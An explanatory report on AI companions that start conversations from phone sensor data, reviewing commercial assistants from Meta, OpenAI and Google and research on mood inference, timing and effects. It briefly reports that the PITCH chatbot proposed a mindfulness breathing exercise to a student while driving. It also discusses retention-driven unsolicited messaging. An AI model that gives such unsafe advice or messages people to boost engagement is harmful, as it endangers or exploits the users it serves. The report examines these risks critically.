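# AI companions that start conversations from phone data: intrusiveness, autonomy and dependence

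## What these companions are and who builds them

A sensor-triggered companion is a chatbot that starts conversations in response to data from its user's phone or wearable. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. For example, if a phone's log shows its owner scrolling through social media at 1:30 in the morning, long after they usually stop, the chatbot might send a message saying that it is late and asking how they feel.

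Other software on the same phone would respond differently that night. A bedtime alarm set for 11 p.m. goes off at 11 p.m., whatever its owner is doing. A chatbot that only answers sends nothing until somebody types. A task assistant, for example one that watches the price of a flight, sends a message about the flight when the price drops. A sensor-triggered companion sends a message because of the person's own behaviour, and the message is about that person.

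The line between companions and task assistants is blurry, because a message about a task, such as a missed run, can also be partly about the person. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement for a personal assistant, lists "adjusting a training plan as the rest of someone's life shifts" among its uses.

### Where an unprompted message comes from

An unprompted message is one that the system sends without a request from the user at that moment. The trigger is usually the time, an earlier conversation or a record of the user's behaviour.

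The simplest trigger is a clock. The program writes at a fixed hour or after the user has been silent for a set time. ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI previewed in 2025, arrived every morning. Some open-source companions use a heartbeat, a timer that runs the model while the user is away to determine whether it should act. A clock needs no information about the user, although the message may draw on a great deal of it.

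Some systems draw on earlier conversations. Meta has tested chatbots that follow up on old chats, and its assistant Muse makes suggestions from details a user mentioned once. In these cases the user did supply the information, though perhaps without expecting it to come up again.

Sensed behaviour covers app use, screen time, location, movement and, with a watch, sleep, all recorded without the person typing anything. Systems that start conversations from this data exist mainly in research, including a prototype that covers 16 scenarios. There is therefore little direct evidence about them, so judging them requires evidence from companions without sensors and from older health programmes that sent messages to phones.

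Email and calendar entries fit none of these headings well. For example, a dentist's appointment confirmation is neither something the user told the chatbot nor something a sensor recorded. Most of the assistants that companies released in 2026 rely on this sort of record.

### The vocabulary of well-timed help

Long before chatbots could hold a conversation, health researchers were sending phone messages to people who wanted to walk more or smoke less, and their terms also apply to AI companions. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is support that a device delivers at moments it selects using data about the person's current state. A decision point is a moment when the system chooses whether to send a message, which might be every five minutes or once a night. A trigger is the condition that makes the system consider a message, such as two hours of late-night social media use.

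A decision rule combines these. In the 1:30 a.m. case, the rule might be to send a check-in if it is past midnight, social media has been open for two hours, and no message has gone out since yesterday, and otherwise to send nothing.

Researchers also distinguish between near-term and long-term outcomes. The near-term outcome is what a single message should change within minutes or hours, such as whether the person puts the phone down within half an hour. The long-term outcome is the purpose of the whole programme, such as better sleep over several months. Designers work with near-term outcomes because they can measure them quickly, and they trust that enough small successes will add up to the long-term one. That trust can be misplaced. If the near-term outcome for the 1:30 message is a reply, a message that keeps the person awake and typing counts as a success, even though it works against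 better sleep.

Researchers run micro-randomised trials to learn whether a message works at the moment it arrives. These trials randomise each person at every decision point, whereas an ordinary trial randomises each person only once, so that half get the app and half do not.

Take an invented example. A hundred people join for a month, and each of them sets off the late-night trigger on ten nights. That makes 1,000 decision points. At each one the program in effect tosses a coin, then either sends the check-in or stays silent. The researchers end up with about 500 nights with a message and about 500 without, and they compare what happened next:

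average near-term effect = (share who put the phone down after a message) − (share who did so after silence)

If the shares are 40% and 30%, the message raised the chance of putting the phone down by 10 percentage points.

The design's advantage is that the same people supply the nights with and without a message, so a habitual night owl counts on both sides of the comparison, and a fairly small group yields a lot of data. The analysis does have to account for the fact that ten nights from one person are not equivalent to one night from each of ten people. The odds of sending a message need not be even, and a careful design excludes moments when a message would be dangerous or pointless, such as when the person is driving. Researchers can also check whether the message worked on weekdays but not weekends, or in the first week but not the fourth.

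A micro-randomised trial shows much less about the long-term outcome, because everybody in it receives some messages and there is no group without them to compare at the end of the month. Finding out whether people sleep better takes an ordinary trial. One night's message can also affect the next night's result, since an irritating message on Monday may make Tuesday's less effective. The 10 points in the example are therefore an average over whatever messages the program had sent before.

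### Meta's follow-up test

A company may build a companion for reasons other than improving users' sleep. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was working on chatbots that would message people first on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The bots came from AI Studio, a Meta tool that lets people create chatbot characters without technical skills. Alignerr, a data-labelling firm, was helping to train them under the name Project Omni, and Business Insider had seen its guidelines.

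SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reports that Meta's guidelines let a bot write only to someone who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days. If the person did not reply to the first message, the bot could not send another. The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* adds that freelance workers simulated such messages and rated them for relevance and friendliness. Bots had to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them. One sample message, from a film bot called "The Maestro of Movie Magic", wished the user a harmonious day, asked about new favourite soundtracks and offered suggestions for the next movie night.

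According to the guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project should "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In the health researchers' terms, retention is the long-term outcome and a reply is the obvious near-term one.

As decision rules, these restrict the number of messages more strictly than anything else. Allowing one message and then silence is a real limit, but people who meet the five-message threshold already talk to the bot a good deal, and none of the reported rules restricts the hour at which a message may arrive. The rule on emotional topics would forbid a bot from asking someone out of the blue, at 1:30 in the morning, how they feel, which is what many sensor-triggered designs are built to do.

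All of these details come from press reports on a contractor's documents. A Meta spokesperson confirmed two of the rules to Business Insider: the user must have started the conversation, and the chatbot stops following up if the user ignores a message. Meta would not say which of the features it had released to the public. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika had already experimented with messaging users first, according to SiliconANGLE.

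### The assistants of autumn 2026

A year later, messaging users first had become a selling point. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, argues that it is the key to the new personal assistants, because people who can ask for anything often ask for nothing. Siegler, an investor and blogger, describes services that monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list to decide what to nudge them about. Siegler thinks people would be driven away by too many nudges, or by nudges that seemed to draw on too much knowledge about them, but that early versions of Meta's and OpenAI's assistants "straddle the line well". This is one enthusiast's experience with work email, and it is little evidence of how people would react to messages about sleep or mood.

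Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026, for phones and the web. It carries out tasks such as booking travel, keeps working after users close the app, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval. It also makes suggestions without being asked. It uses what people tell it, data from the apps they connect and, as Social Media Today reported, their Facebook and Instagram profiles. In Meta's example, Muse turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

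Users choose which apps Muse can access, and they can later disconnect any of them or tell Muse to forget a particular detail. In its launch announcement, Meta doesn't mention location, screen time or app use as triggers for Muse's unprompted suggestions. It also doesn't mention a setting that turns off those suggestions but leaves the rest of Muse running. The controls it describes limit the information available to Muse, which is a clumsier option for someone who likes the assistant and only wants it to stop messaging first.

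The business model has also changed. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta says it carries no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Without ads, Meta probably has less incentive to prolong conversations, but it still has some because subscribers who lose interest stop paying.

OpenAI began with Pulse, which Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) introduced as a preview in which ChatGPT would start conversations itself. Pulse did research overnight and presented the results as cards the next morning. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, it drew on past chats, stored memories and the user's feedback. Gmail and Google Calendar stayed off unless the user switched on "Allow proactive activity", and another setting turned Pulse off. OpenAI later decided to retire Pulse and pointed users to scheduled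 tasks, where they ask for a daily briefing and say what should be in it. OpenAI wrote that it had learned that proactive features are most useful when they are "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user".

OpenAI went further with Dots, introduced on 29 September 2026. These agents pursue a user's goals between conversations. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). While nobody is talking to it, a dot can review the connected apps and run scheduled checks. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) describes this background work as read-only, meaning the dot can look things up but not change them.

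In late October OpenAI also began testing ordinary text messages from dots with American subscribers to its Pro plan. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the dot will "text you proactively with updates that may be relevant for you". The user has to turn this on in the dot's profile, and it gives the dot no access to other text conversations. In December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are practical: an unexpected rise in an internet bill, a $300 price drop on a television the user has already bought, and a clash in a volunteer rota.

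The documented signals come from bills, shops and calendars. In its release notes on dots, OpenAI mentions no triggers based on screen time, app use or location, and it explains how to turn texting on but not off. The notes may not cover everything a dot can sense, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index lists separate articles on a dot's controls and on what it can access.

One feature that OpenAI released alongside dots is closer to the health researchers' model. It lets users set an automation to start when something changes in a connected app. Users write both the trigger and the decision rule, describing in their own words what ChatGPT should follow and what it should do about it. Meta wrote both for its follow-up test, and the reports on that test mention no comparable feature.

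Google has been slower to market an assistant of this kind, but it has run experiments. In June 2026 it was testing Dreambeans, an app that composes a daily set of personalised stories. With the user's permission, the app combines information from Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and Search history. Google's description does not mention screen time or location. In an example from a Google product manager, the app used an email confirming a delivery of puppy treats to offer tips on training with them. Google stresses that the set of stories is finite and is not meant to encourage endless scrolling. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google tests proactive AI guidance app*, still found the idea "a little intrusive, and maybe a little creepy as well". Google's researchers have also worked on how assistants interrupt people. Google Research's *Sensible Agent*, a 2025 framework that is not a product, aims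 to provide unobtrusive help on augmented-reality glasses.

Siegler thinks it is "crazy" that Google did not do this first, since it probably holds the email and calendar data that Meta and OpenAI must ask people to connect. Siegler also thinks Apple is in a similar or better position because of the iPhone. Both companies have an even larger advantage with sensor-triggered companions, because they make the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, and those systems already log which apps a person opens, for how long, and where.

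## How phone signals become an opening message

*Context-Aware Intelligent Chatbot Framework Leveraging Mobile Sensing* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a companion app turns sensor readings into messages. The Android app collects data about the phone's use and movement and compares it with a list of situations. When one of them applies, the app has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, write to the user. Five students tried the app for two weeks.

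### From readings to scenarios

The app reads the phone's location every 5 seconds. Every 30 seconds it checks which app is open and how long the user has spent in each one. The accelerometer and gyroscope, which measure movement and rotation, take 50 readings a second, and the light sensor takes five. The app also counts nearby Bluetooth devices once a minute and records when the screen turns on or off. If it ran around the clock, it would collect 17,280 location readings and more than four million accelerometer readings a day.

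Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier system that fed processed sensor data directly to a language model. They say this approach needs long inputs and a very capable model, and still misses much of the data's meaning. Between the data and the model, they put 16 scenarios drawn from behavioural research and interviews. Some scenarios concern exercise, such as running or sitting for too long. Others cover daily routine (waking, napping, insomnia, meals), places (arriving at work, leaving it) and phone use (music, late-night binge-watching, excessive app use). Each scenario is a yes-or-no question about the sensor readings, and the app starts a conversation when the answer is yes.

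The fully worked example is excessive app use. The app log records which social apps the person uses and for how long. The clock limits the scenario to between midnight and 6 a.m. Location helps establish whether the person is at home or at least staying put, and the screen status confirms that the display is on. The example threshold is more than two hours of cumulative use during that period.

Read literally, that rule cannot trigger a message before 2 a.m., because the count starts at midnight. Somebody who uses TikTok from 10 p.m. to 1:45 a.m. gets no message, while a nurse who comes home from a late shift at 3 a.m., scrolls until just after five and sleeps until noon gets one. The log holds only app names and durations, so two hours of writing to a friend on Weibo, a Chinese social network, look the same as two hours of scrolling.

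### From scenario to message

Once usage passes the threshold, the app sends GPT-4o a trigger phrase and a prompt in four parts:

- The role casts the model as a "behavior-aware companion" that offers gentle emotional support without intruding.
- The task is to reflect with the user on their recent phone use and suggest something small, such as a breathing exercise, a break or a way to prepare for sleep.
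- The requirement is to be supportive and non-judgmental, and to encourage reflection instead of enforcing anything.
- The style reference asks for a friendly, calm and conversational tone.

GPT-4o combines these instructions with the recent conversation history and current usage data. In the published example, it remarks that the user has been scrolling for quite a while and adds, "maybe your mind is trying to unwind?" It asks how they are feeling and offers to suggest something relaxing if they are tired but restless. The user can type an answer or react with an emoji, and the app can read the message aloud.

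In this design, the rule determines when to send a message, and the model only writes it. Zhang and colleagues describe no step at which GPT-4o could assess the situation and decide not to send a message, as a model on a heartbeat timer can. A newer model would probably write a better message, but the timing would be the same.

When the scenario fires, the trigger phrase, the prompt and any accompanying history and usage data go to GPT-4o. Separately, the app copies new sensor records once a day from a database on the phone to the researchers' server, which keeps a separate database for each user. A person's full location trail therefore leaves the phone, even though GPT-4o does not need it to write the late-night message. Microsoft's Azure service is another recipient because it provides the voice. Zhang and colleagues say that future versions will do more of the processing on the phone.

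### Five students, two weeks

The five testers, three women and two men, installed the app on their own phones. On average, it identified 84% of the scenarios correctly. Accuracy was 92% for excessive app use and 87% for the end of the school or working day, but only 76% for prolonged sitting, probably because a student concentrating on an essay and a student doing nothing in particular produce nearly the same readings. One tester received fitness tips on a bus because the app mistook the ride for a run.

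These accuracy percentages do not separate missed cases from false alarms. The difference matters to users because they will not notice a check-in that never arrives, but a false alarm means that someone sitting on a bus gets a message about running.

All five students gave the app at least 4.2 out of 5 for relevance and companionship. One said the reminders had never felt intrusive, though another wanted a snooze button. Four reported cutting their late-night use of social apps by 30–50% after receiving reminders. That figure is the students' own estimate, although the prototype logged app use every 30 seconds throughout, so the researchers could in principle have measured the change.

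The study had no control group and no nights on which the app detected scrolling but deliberately stayed silent. The students may have scrolled less because they knew the app was recording them, because an exam was coming up, or because the novelty of the study made them think about their phones. People also tend to give researchers the answers they seem to want. A micro-randomised trial would have removed only a few of these doubts with a group this size, since five people over 14 nights provide at most 70 nights to compare.

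Even taken at face value, four out of five is a very loose estimate. The true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99% (exact 95% confidence interval). The unfavourable findings are just as uncertain: three of the five were uncomfortable with constant monitoring, which gives a range of 15% to 95%. A group this small would also probably miss rarer problems. If one user in ten found such messages distressing, 59% of groups of five would include no such person.

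The pilot, which had five volunteers, shows that the system is technically feasible. An ordinary phone can collect the data, the scenarios trigger often enough to be useful, and GPT-4o can turn a trigger into a message that at least some people appreciate. The pilot also revealed a few ways the system can go wrong, but it cannot show that the messages changed anyone's behaviour.

### What two hours of scrolling reveals

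To send the late-night message, the companion has to infer that the person is scrolling, that they feel restless or low, and that they would welcome a message about it. The pilot's accuracy figures cover only the first inference. Phones detect scrolling fairly well because the operating system already records which app is open. It is less clear whether two hours of scrolling is a sign of trouble.

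In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of problematic social media use in how people felt after a session. For a week, 21 Android users aged 18 to 33 answered a short survey after closing a social media app, rating 1,445 sessions in total. The survey asked how much they regretted the session and whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. People regretted longer sessions more, but the gap between intended and actual time was a much stronger predictor of regret. When the analysis included both, the coefficient for duration fell from 0.36 to 0.18, while the coefficient for the gap fell only from 0.76 to 0.72.

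People gave the two ratings in the same survey, so annoyance about a session may have affected their memory of how long they had meant to stay. Still, the result is a problem for a two-hour rule, because a phone can measure duration precisely but has no record of what the person intended unless it asks. The evidence better supports the rule's restriction to night hours. People regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than daytime sessions, even after Ahmed and colleagues allowed for the greater length of the night sessions.

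They also tried to predict from phone data, before a session began, whether the user would regret it more than usual. The score was how often the model ranked a regretted session above one that wasn't, so guessing would give 50%. For a person whose data the model had never seen, it scored 53.6%. After training on that person's own sessions, it scored 73.2%, although only five of the 21 participants reached 70%. The personal score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers divided each person's sessions at random, so the model could learn from sessions that happened after the ones it was predicting. A companion that waits for two hours of scrolling has more information than a forecast made beforehand, but personal data improved the predictions from close to guessing to moderately useful, which suggests that using the same threshold for everybody will suit some people and not others.

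### Reading feelings from a phone

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to infer mood and depression from phone data. Many report their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of real cases a system catches) and specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly rules out). For yes-or-no questions, guessing or always giving the same answer scores 0.5, however common the condition is.

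A model can do well on the people it learned from and fail on a new group. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gathered phone and Fitbit data, along with regular questionnaires, from 497 students at one American university during the spring terms of 2018 to 2021. They then tested 18 algorithms on identifying students who had reported at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The best algorithm scored 0.691 when it learned from the first 80% of each person's data and predicted the rest, but only 0.502 on a year of data it had not seen. The highest score for any algorithm on an unseen year was 0.547.

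The pandemic fell in the middle of the study, and daily step counts dropped by nearly half. A simple program trained on data from 100 participants could identify which year a student's daily data came from 91% of the time. Such differences can make transfer between years harder, even though the students attended the same university and were studied in the same season. Xu and colleagues found that short sleep and frequent unlocking of the phone at night went with higher depression scores in every year, which supports the intuition behind the late-night scenario. These were the strongest links they found, but they report only that the correlations exceeded 0.1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A correlation that weak reveals very little about an individual student, even if it holds across hundreds.

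Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, studied 329,000 mood ratings from 678 people in eight countries, including Denmark and Mongolia. They found that models that infer mood from phone data work less well in countries they were not trained on.

Newer language models have improved accuracy only modestly. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, trained a small model to describe two weeks of behaviour in words and then predict a questionnaire score from that description alone. On years of the GLOBEM data not used in training, its anxiety predictions were off by an average of 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.28 for the best earlier method. GPT-5.0, a large general model given the data directly with no special training, was off by 1.37 on anxiety and 1.68 on depression, which was worse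 than older and much simpler methods. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning*, also found that language models were generally less accurate than conventional ones at forecasting students' symptoms a week ahead. Adding information about the individual student improved the forecasts a great deal, particularly for severe cases.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses GPT-5.4 without training it on the task. Four copies of the model each examine one kind of behaviour (sleep, activity, movement between places or phone use), a fifth combines their reports, and a sixth estimates how the person would now answer the questionnaire. On GLOBEM data from 124 people, the system classified whether symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened with a balanced accuracy of 0.57 for depression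 and 0.43 for anxiety, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

OAK-Mind starts from a questionnaire that the person has filled in and compares two fortnights at least 50 days apart. A slow change over two months might be a good reason to check in at some point, but it gives little indication of how someone feels at 2:10 a.m. on a given night. When a late-night companion writes "maybe your mind is trying to unwind?", it is guessing how the person feels at that moment.

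### Whether the person wants a message

A person can feel bad without wanting company, or want company while busy cooking dinner. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, predict these states separately. They used records from an earlier five-week study in which cancer survivors answered three surveys a day while their phones collected sensor data. Each survey asked how the person felt, whether they wanted to change their emotional state, and whether they were available for some form of support, and it also requested a brief diary entry. PULSE predicted the answers of 50 of these people on a total of 4,112 occasions. It used only past data and sent no messages.

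Wang and colleagues let a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, query a participant's data instead of giving it one fixed summary. The model can retrieve an overview of the day, examine a few hours of screen use in more detail, compare a reading with what is normal for that person at that time of day, and look up similar days in the person's past or similar cases among other participants. A typical prediction takes 6 to 12 such requests. The researchers ran the system both with and without the diary entry for the moment being predicted.

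| What PULSE predicted | Balanced accuracy without the current diary entry | Balanced accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings high for this person | 0.595 | 0.720 |
| Negative feelings high for this person | 0.591 | 0.716 |
| Wanting to change one's emotional state | 0.651 | 0.743 |
| Being available for support | 0.713 | 0.722 |

A few words from a diary entry considerably improve the estimate of a person's feelings but barely improve the estimate of their availability. This makes sense because a diary entry is about feelings, while availability probably depends more on routine and what the person is doing. But a companion has to interrupt the person to ask for a diary entry. Zhang and colleagues' late-night message asks how the person is feeling, so the companion gets this information only after interrupting them.

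People can feel bad without wanting help, as one case from Wang and colleagues shows. A participant wrote about a close friend's funeral that day and worry over a mother's failing health. Similar entries by other people often came with a wish for emotional relief, but this participant had reported being both available and keen to change their emotional state on only 6% of earlier occasions. PULSE correctly predicted that they did not want to change it this time either, whereas a rule that sent a comforting message after every bereavement would have sent an unwanted one. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the system gets such cases right.

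The availability figure of 0.713 is "without a diary" only in the sense that the model did not see the current entry. It could still look up the person's earlier answers about availability and mood, so it relied on people who had been filling in surveys three times a day, which few users of a commercial companion would do. The person also completed the survey on all 4,112 occasions, and someone who has just answered a survey is more likely than average to have a free moment. The data therefore leave out the moments when people ignored their phones, which matter most for judging interruptions.

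The score also pools everybody's entries. When Wang and colleagues calculated it separately for each person, the score for availability averaged only 0.603, even with the diary. One likely reason is that distinguishing participants who are nearly always available from those who seldom are can raise the pooled score. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't help to choose between Tuesday at nine and Tuesday at eleven for the same person.

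When the researchers gave the same model a fixed summary and a single chance to answer, its score for predicting availability without the diary fell to 0.542. The investigating version had more information and more freedom, so it is unclear from this comparison which made the difference. That version also took 30 to 90 seconds and about 88,000 tokens (word fragments) of input per prediction, which is a lot of computing for deciding whether to start a conversation.

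PULSE's two questions don't quite establish whether someone wants a companion to start a conversation. People who want to calm down may prefer to do it alone, and people who are available for support in general may not want it from a chatbot prompted by their screen time.

### How many messages would arrive at a good time

A balanced accuracy of 0.713 sounds fairly good, but how it would feel to a user depends on how often they are available in the first place. The following calculation is an illustration and not a result from PULSE. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.713, and that the system sends a message whenever it predicts that the person is available:

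well-timed messages = 0.713 × moments when the person is available

badly timed messages = (1 − 0.713) × moments when the person is not

Suppose there are 1,000 decision points and the person is available at 300 of them. The system sends 214 well-timed messages and 201 badly timed ones. If the person is available at only 100, it sends about 71 well-timed messages and 258 badly timed ones.

| Moments available, out of 1,000 | Well-timed messages | Badly timed messages | Share well timed | Share well timed if sent at random |
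|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 456 | 103 | 82% | 64% |
| 300 | 214 | 201 | 52% | 30% |
| 100 | 71 | 258 | 22% | 10% |

The system is equally accurate in all three rows and always does better than sending at random. In the bottom row, it more than doubles the share of well-timed messages, but more than three out of four still arrive at a bad moment, because even a modest error rate across 900 unavailable moments produces many false alarms.

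The top row is close to the situation in PULSE, where people reported being available on 64% of occasions. The figure for a real companion would probably be lower, partly because the surveys missed some moments and partly because being available is not enough. In the same group, people wanted to change their emotional state on 35% of occasions. If the two were independent, both would be true at about 225 moments in 1,000. No study cited here gives the corresponding figure for people on their phones at 2 a.m. Being awake and holding the phone makes them more likely to be available, but many may be using it because they do not want to talk.

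A designer can improve the odds that a message is welcome by having the system write only when it is more certain. Each PULSE prediction came with the model's own confidence rating. Balanced accuracy in predicting whether people wanted to change their emotional state was about 66% at the lowest confidence level and 92% at the highest. Only 348 predictions were at the highest level, roughly one for every twelve survey entries. A companion that wrote only at that level would miss many moments when a message would have been welcome.

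## What unprompted contact achieves

A well-timed message may still not help. Wang and colleagues, writing about PULSE, point out that accurately predicting when people want support does not establish that acting on the prediction helps them.

Saying that unprompted contact "helps" can refer to engagement, behaviour or wellbeing, and studies often conflate the three. Engagement means that people reply, open the app more often and keep it installed. Behaviour change means, for example, putting the phone down at 1:30 a.m. or walking more. Wellbeing covers lower stress, better mood and fewer symptoms of depression. Engagement is by far the easiest to measure because the app logs it automatically. Measuring behaviour usually requires a sensor, and measuring wellbeing requires questionnaires and time.

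### How ComPeer decides to write

*ComPeer* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that engagement can rise without any gain in wellbeing. It describes a chatbot for stressed university students that uses GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and runs on the Chinese messaging app QQ. The chatbot uses no phone sensors, only a short profile of each student and their chats.

ComPeer treats a conversation as over when a student has written nothing for five minutes. GPT-4 then searches the conversation for an event to follow up on, such as an illness, a bad mood, a difficulty or a plan, and picks a time later that day to bring it up. If a student says at seven in the evening that they're nervous about tomorrow's presentation, ComPeer might schedule a message for ten asking how the slides are going. Liu and colleagues limited these follow-ups to the same day because the model often chose poor times on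 later days. At midnight, GPT-4 also reviews the previous day's chats for negative feelings, difficulties and plans, and uses them to draw up a schedule for the new day.

Not every scheduled message goes out. GPT-4 gives each event an importance score from 0 to 1. When the time comes, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the message only if the score is higher, which means that:

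chance of sending = importance score

In a made-up example, a failed exam scored at 0.9 would lead to a message nine times out of ten, and a dinner with friends scored at 0.2 would lead to a message two times out of ten. If a student doesn't answer an unprompted message, the program sends no more for three hours.

Liu and colleagues added these limits after testing a prototype that sent a message whenever an event came due, an average of 6.6 times a day. The testers found that tiring and sometimes annoying. The final version sent 202 messages to 12 students in a week, about 2.4 a day each. The three-hour pause has a weakness because it depends only on whether the student replies. Even if a student replies asking for fewer messages, the next one can go out on schedule.

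### More conversation, similar stress

Liu and colleagues tested ComPeer on 24 students, most of whom reported high stress. They randomly assigned half to ComPeer and half to a version that had the same memory and replied in the same way but never wrote first. They asked everyone to chat at least once a day and fill in a questionnaire each evening.

| Result after one week | With unprompted messages | Without |
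|---|---|---|
| Conversations the student started | 7.83 | 10.58 |
| Conversations that followed an unprompted message | 11.92 | none |
| Stress score (0 to 40), before and after | about 24, then 20 | about 24, then 17 |
| Average relief when talking to the bot (1 to 7) | 4.77 | 4.77 |
| Daily change in relief | +0.122 | −0.024 |
| Daily change in feeling that its advice matters | +0.128 | +0.006 |
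| Daily change in feeling helped out of difficulties | −0.146 | −0.023 |
| Daily change in feeling cared for | −0.024 | +0.083 |

Students with ComPeer had nearly twice as many conversations as students whose bot only answered, averaging 19.75 against 10.58. They started somewhat fewer themselves, so ComPeer's messages may have replaced some contact that would have happened anyway. Stress fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, and in raw numbers it fell further among the students whose bot only answered. ComPeer did very well at re-engagement, the aim of Meta's follow-up test, but its stress results were no better.

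The results don't show that either bot reduced stress, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. People who join a study because they are having a stressful time often feel better a week later whatever they do.

Relief averaged 4.77 out of 7 in both groups, but it rose by roughly 0.7 points over the week in the group that received unprompted messages and barely changed in the other. Three students attributed the rise to messages that followed up on a worry from the day before. The feeling of getting important advice rose similarly.

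Other trends favoured the group without unprompted messages. Students with ComPeer rated the bot's help with difficulties about 0.9 points lower by the end of the week, while the other group's rating hardly changed. The sense of being cared for grew only in the group without unprompted messages, although the difference between those two trends could easily be chance (p = 0.074, above the usual cut-off of 0.05). One ComPeer user said they had started to take its care for granted. The average rating for care over the whole week was still higher with ComPeer, at 5.71 against 4.95, but the difference was not significant once Liu and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

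The trends differed significantly between the groups on three of the eleven questions about the bot, two in favour of unprompted messages and one against. With only 12 students in each group and eleven comparisons, none of these differences is strong evidence by itself.

The content of the messages may also have mattered. Of ComPeer's 202 messages, 124 (61%) described the bot's invented day, including breakfasts, seminars and a trip to karaoke. Students rated their satisfaction with these at 4.95 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.60 for messages that asked about the student's own state or work. This difference, too, was only marginally significant (p = 0.091). Some students enjoyed the bot's news and found it companionable. Three found it stressful, one of them because the bot was "constantly studying hard", and another disliked its repeated invitations to play basketball.

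In the second week all 24 students used ComPeer. Five of those who had just switched to it said they talked to it more at first and then less, and one blamed its repeated messages for the drop. The researchers then left it running for a third week without telling the students whether to keep using it, and 16 used it on at least two days. This suggests the students were interested in it and not just being polite to the researchers, but it is again a finding about engagement.

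### Saying yes to a planning coach

A conversation can also produce promises, which are closer to a change in behaviour. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) examines what people write to PITCH, a GPT-4 chatbot on the workplace messaging service Slack. In October 2024, 12 graduate students used it for 14 days. At times the students had picked, PITCH asked every morning about their plans for the day and every evening how those plans had gone. The clock triggered these messages, and PITCH had no sensor data.

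Eleven of the 12 students listed their tasks when PITCH prompted them, and ten took up at least one of its suggestions. One student had no time for a five-minute break between meetings but agreed to take a few deep breaths instead, and reported that evening that it had been "really beneficial". Five students sent updates without being asked, including the message about lunch that gave the study its title. Abbas and colleagues interpret these updates as a sign that the students felt accountable to the bot.

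Still, students left PITCH's last message unanswered in 109 of the 336 conversations (32%). On average, they ignored a message in 24% of their turns in a conversation and refused a suggestion in 2.5%. Counting only refusals would make almost all of the suggestions look welcome.

Each student used two versions of PITCH, for a week each. One kept the same broad goal every day, while the other rotated through specific goals such as mindfulness, focused work and exercise. Students accepted suggestions more often with the rotating version (10.5% of turns against 6.6%) and refused them more often (3.7% against 1.2%). A specific suggestion probably gives people something definite to accept or reject. The rotating version also tended to stick to its goal of the day after a student had explained why it didn't suit them, which may explain some of the refusals.

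Abbas and colleagues analysed only the conversations, so their only evidence that behaviour changed is what the students told PITCH. Reports of progress, finished tasks or changed plans made up 18% of the students' turns in an average conversation, and some, like the one about deep breaths, described following a suggestion. These reports were not checked against any other record, but they are better evidence than a student's agreement to a suggestion. For example, PITCH proposed a mindfulness exercise for the rest stops on one student's car journey and, when asked for an example, described a breathing pattern, which the student cheerfully agreed to do while driving. The study also had no comparison group, so the students might have planned their days just as well with a notebook.

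### Prompts to walk, and how they fade

The evidence about behaviour is better for walking, because phones and watches count steps whether or not anyone replies. HeartSteps, an early micro-randomised trial, sent people physical activity suggestions suited to their situation up to five times a day for six weeks. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial with heart patients, reports that the average step count in HeartSteps was 24% higher after a suggestion than when none was sent. Because the trial randomised several moments each day, the 24% applies to the steps people took after a suggestion, not to their daily total.

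The effect was concentrated near the beginning, which the 24% average can hide. In a hypothetical case, an increase that started at 48% on the first day and fell in a straight line to zero on the last would also average 24%, but anyone who kept using the app after that would get interruptions and no extra steps. This matters for companions because companies presumably hope that people will keep them for longer than six weeks.

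A second trial, DIAMANTE, sent daily text messages to students and found a similar pattern. According to its report, *daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, motivational texts added 717 steps a day (p = 0.083). Feedback texts did not seem to help. Their estimated effect was 276 fewer steps, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). The benefit of messaging again shrank over time.

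A follow-up trial, HeartSteps II, extends the design to a year. Under its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, participants wear a Fitbit for at least ten hours a day while the app keeps randomising its walking suggestions. A year is long enough to see whether an effect disappears or settles at a lower level. Like other micro-randomised trials, though, the trial cannot show whether the app made people more active by the end.

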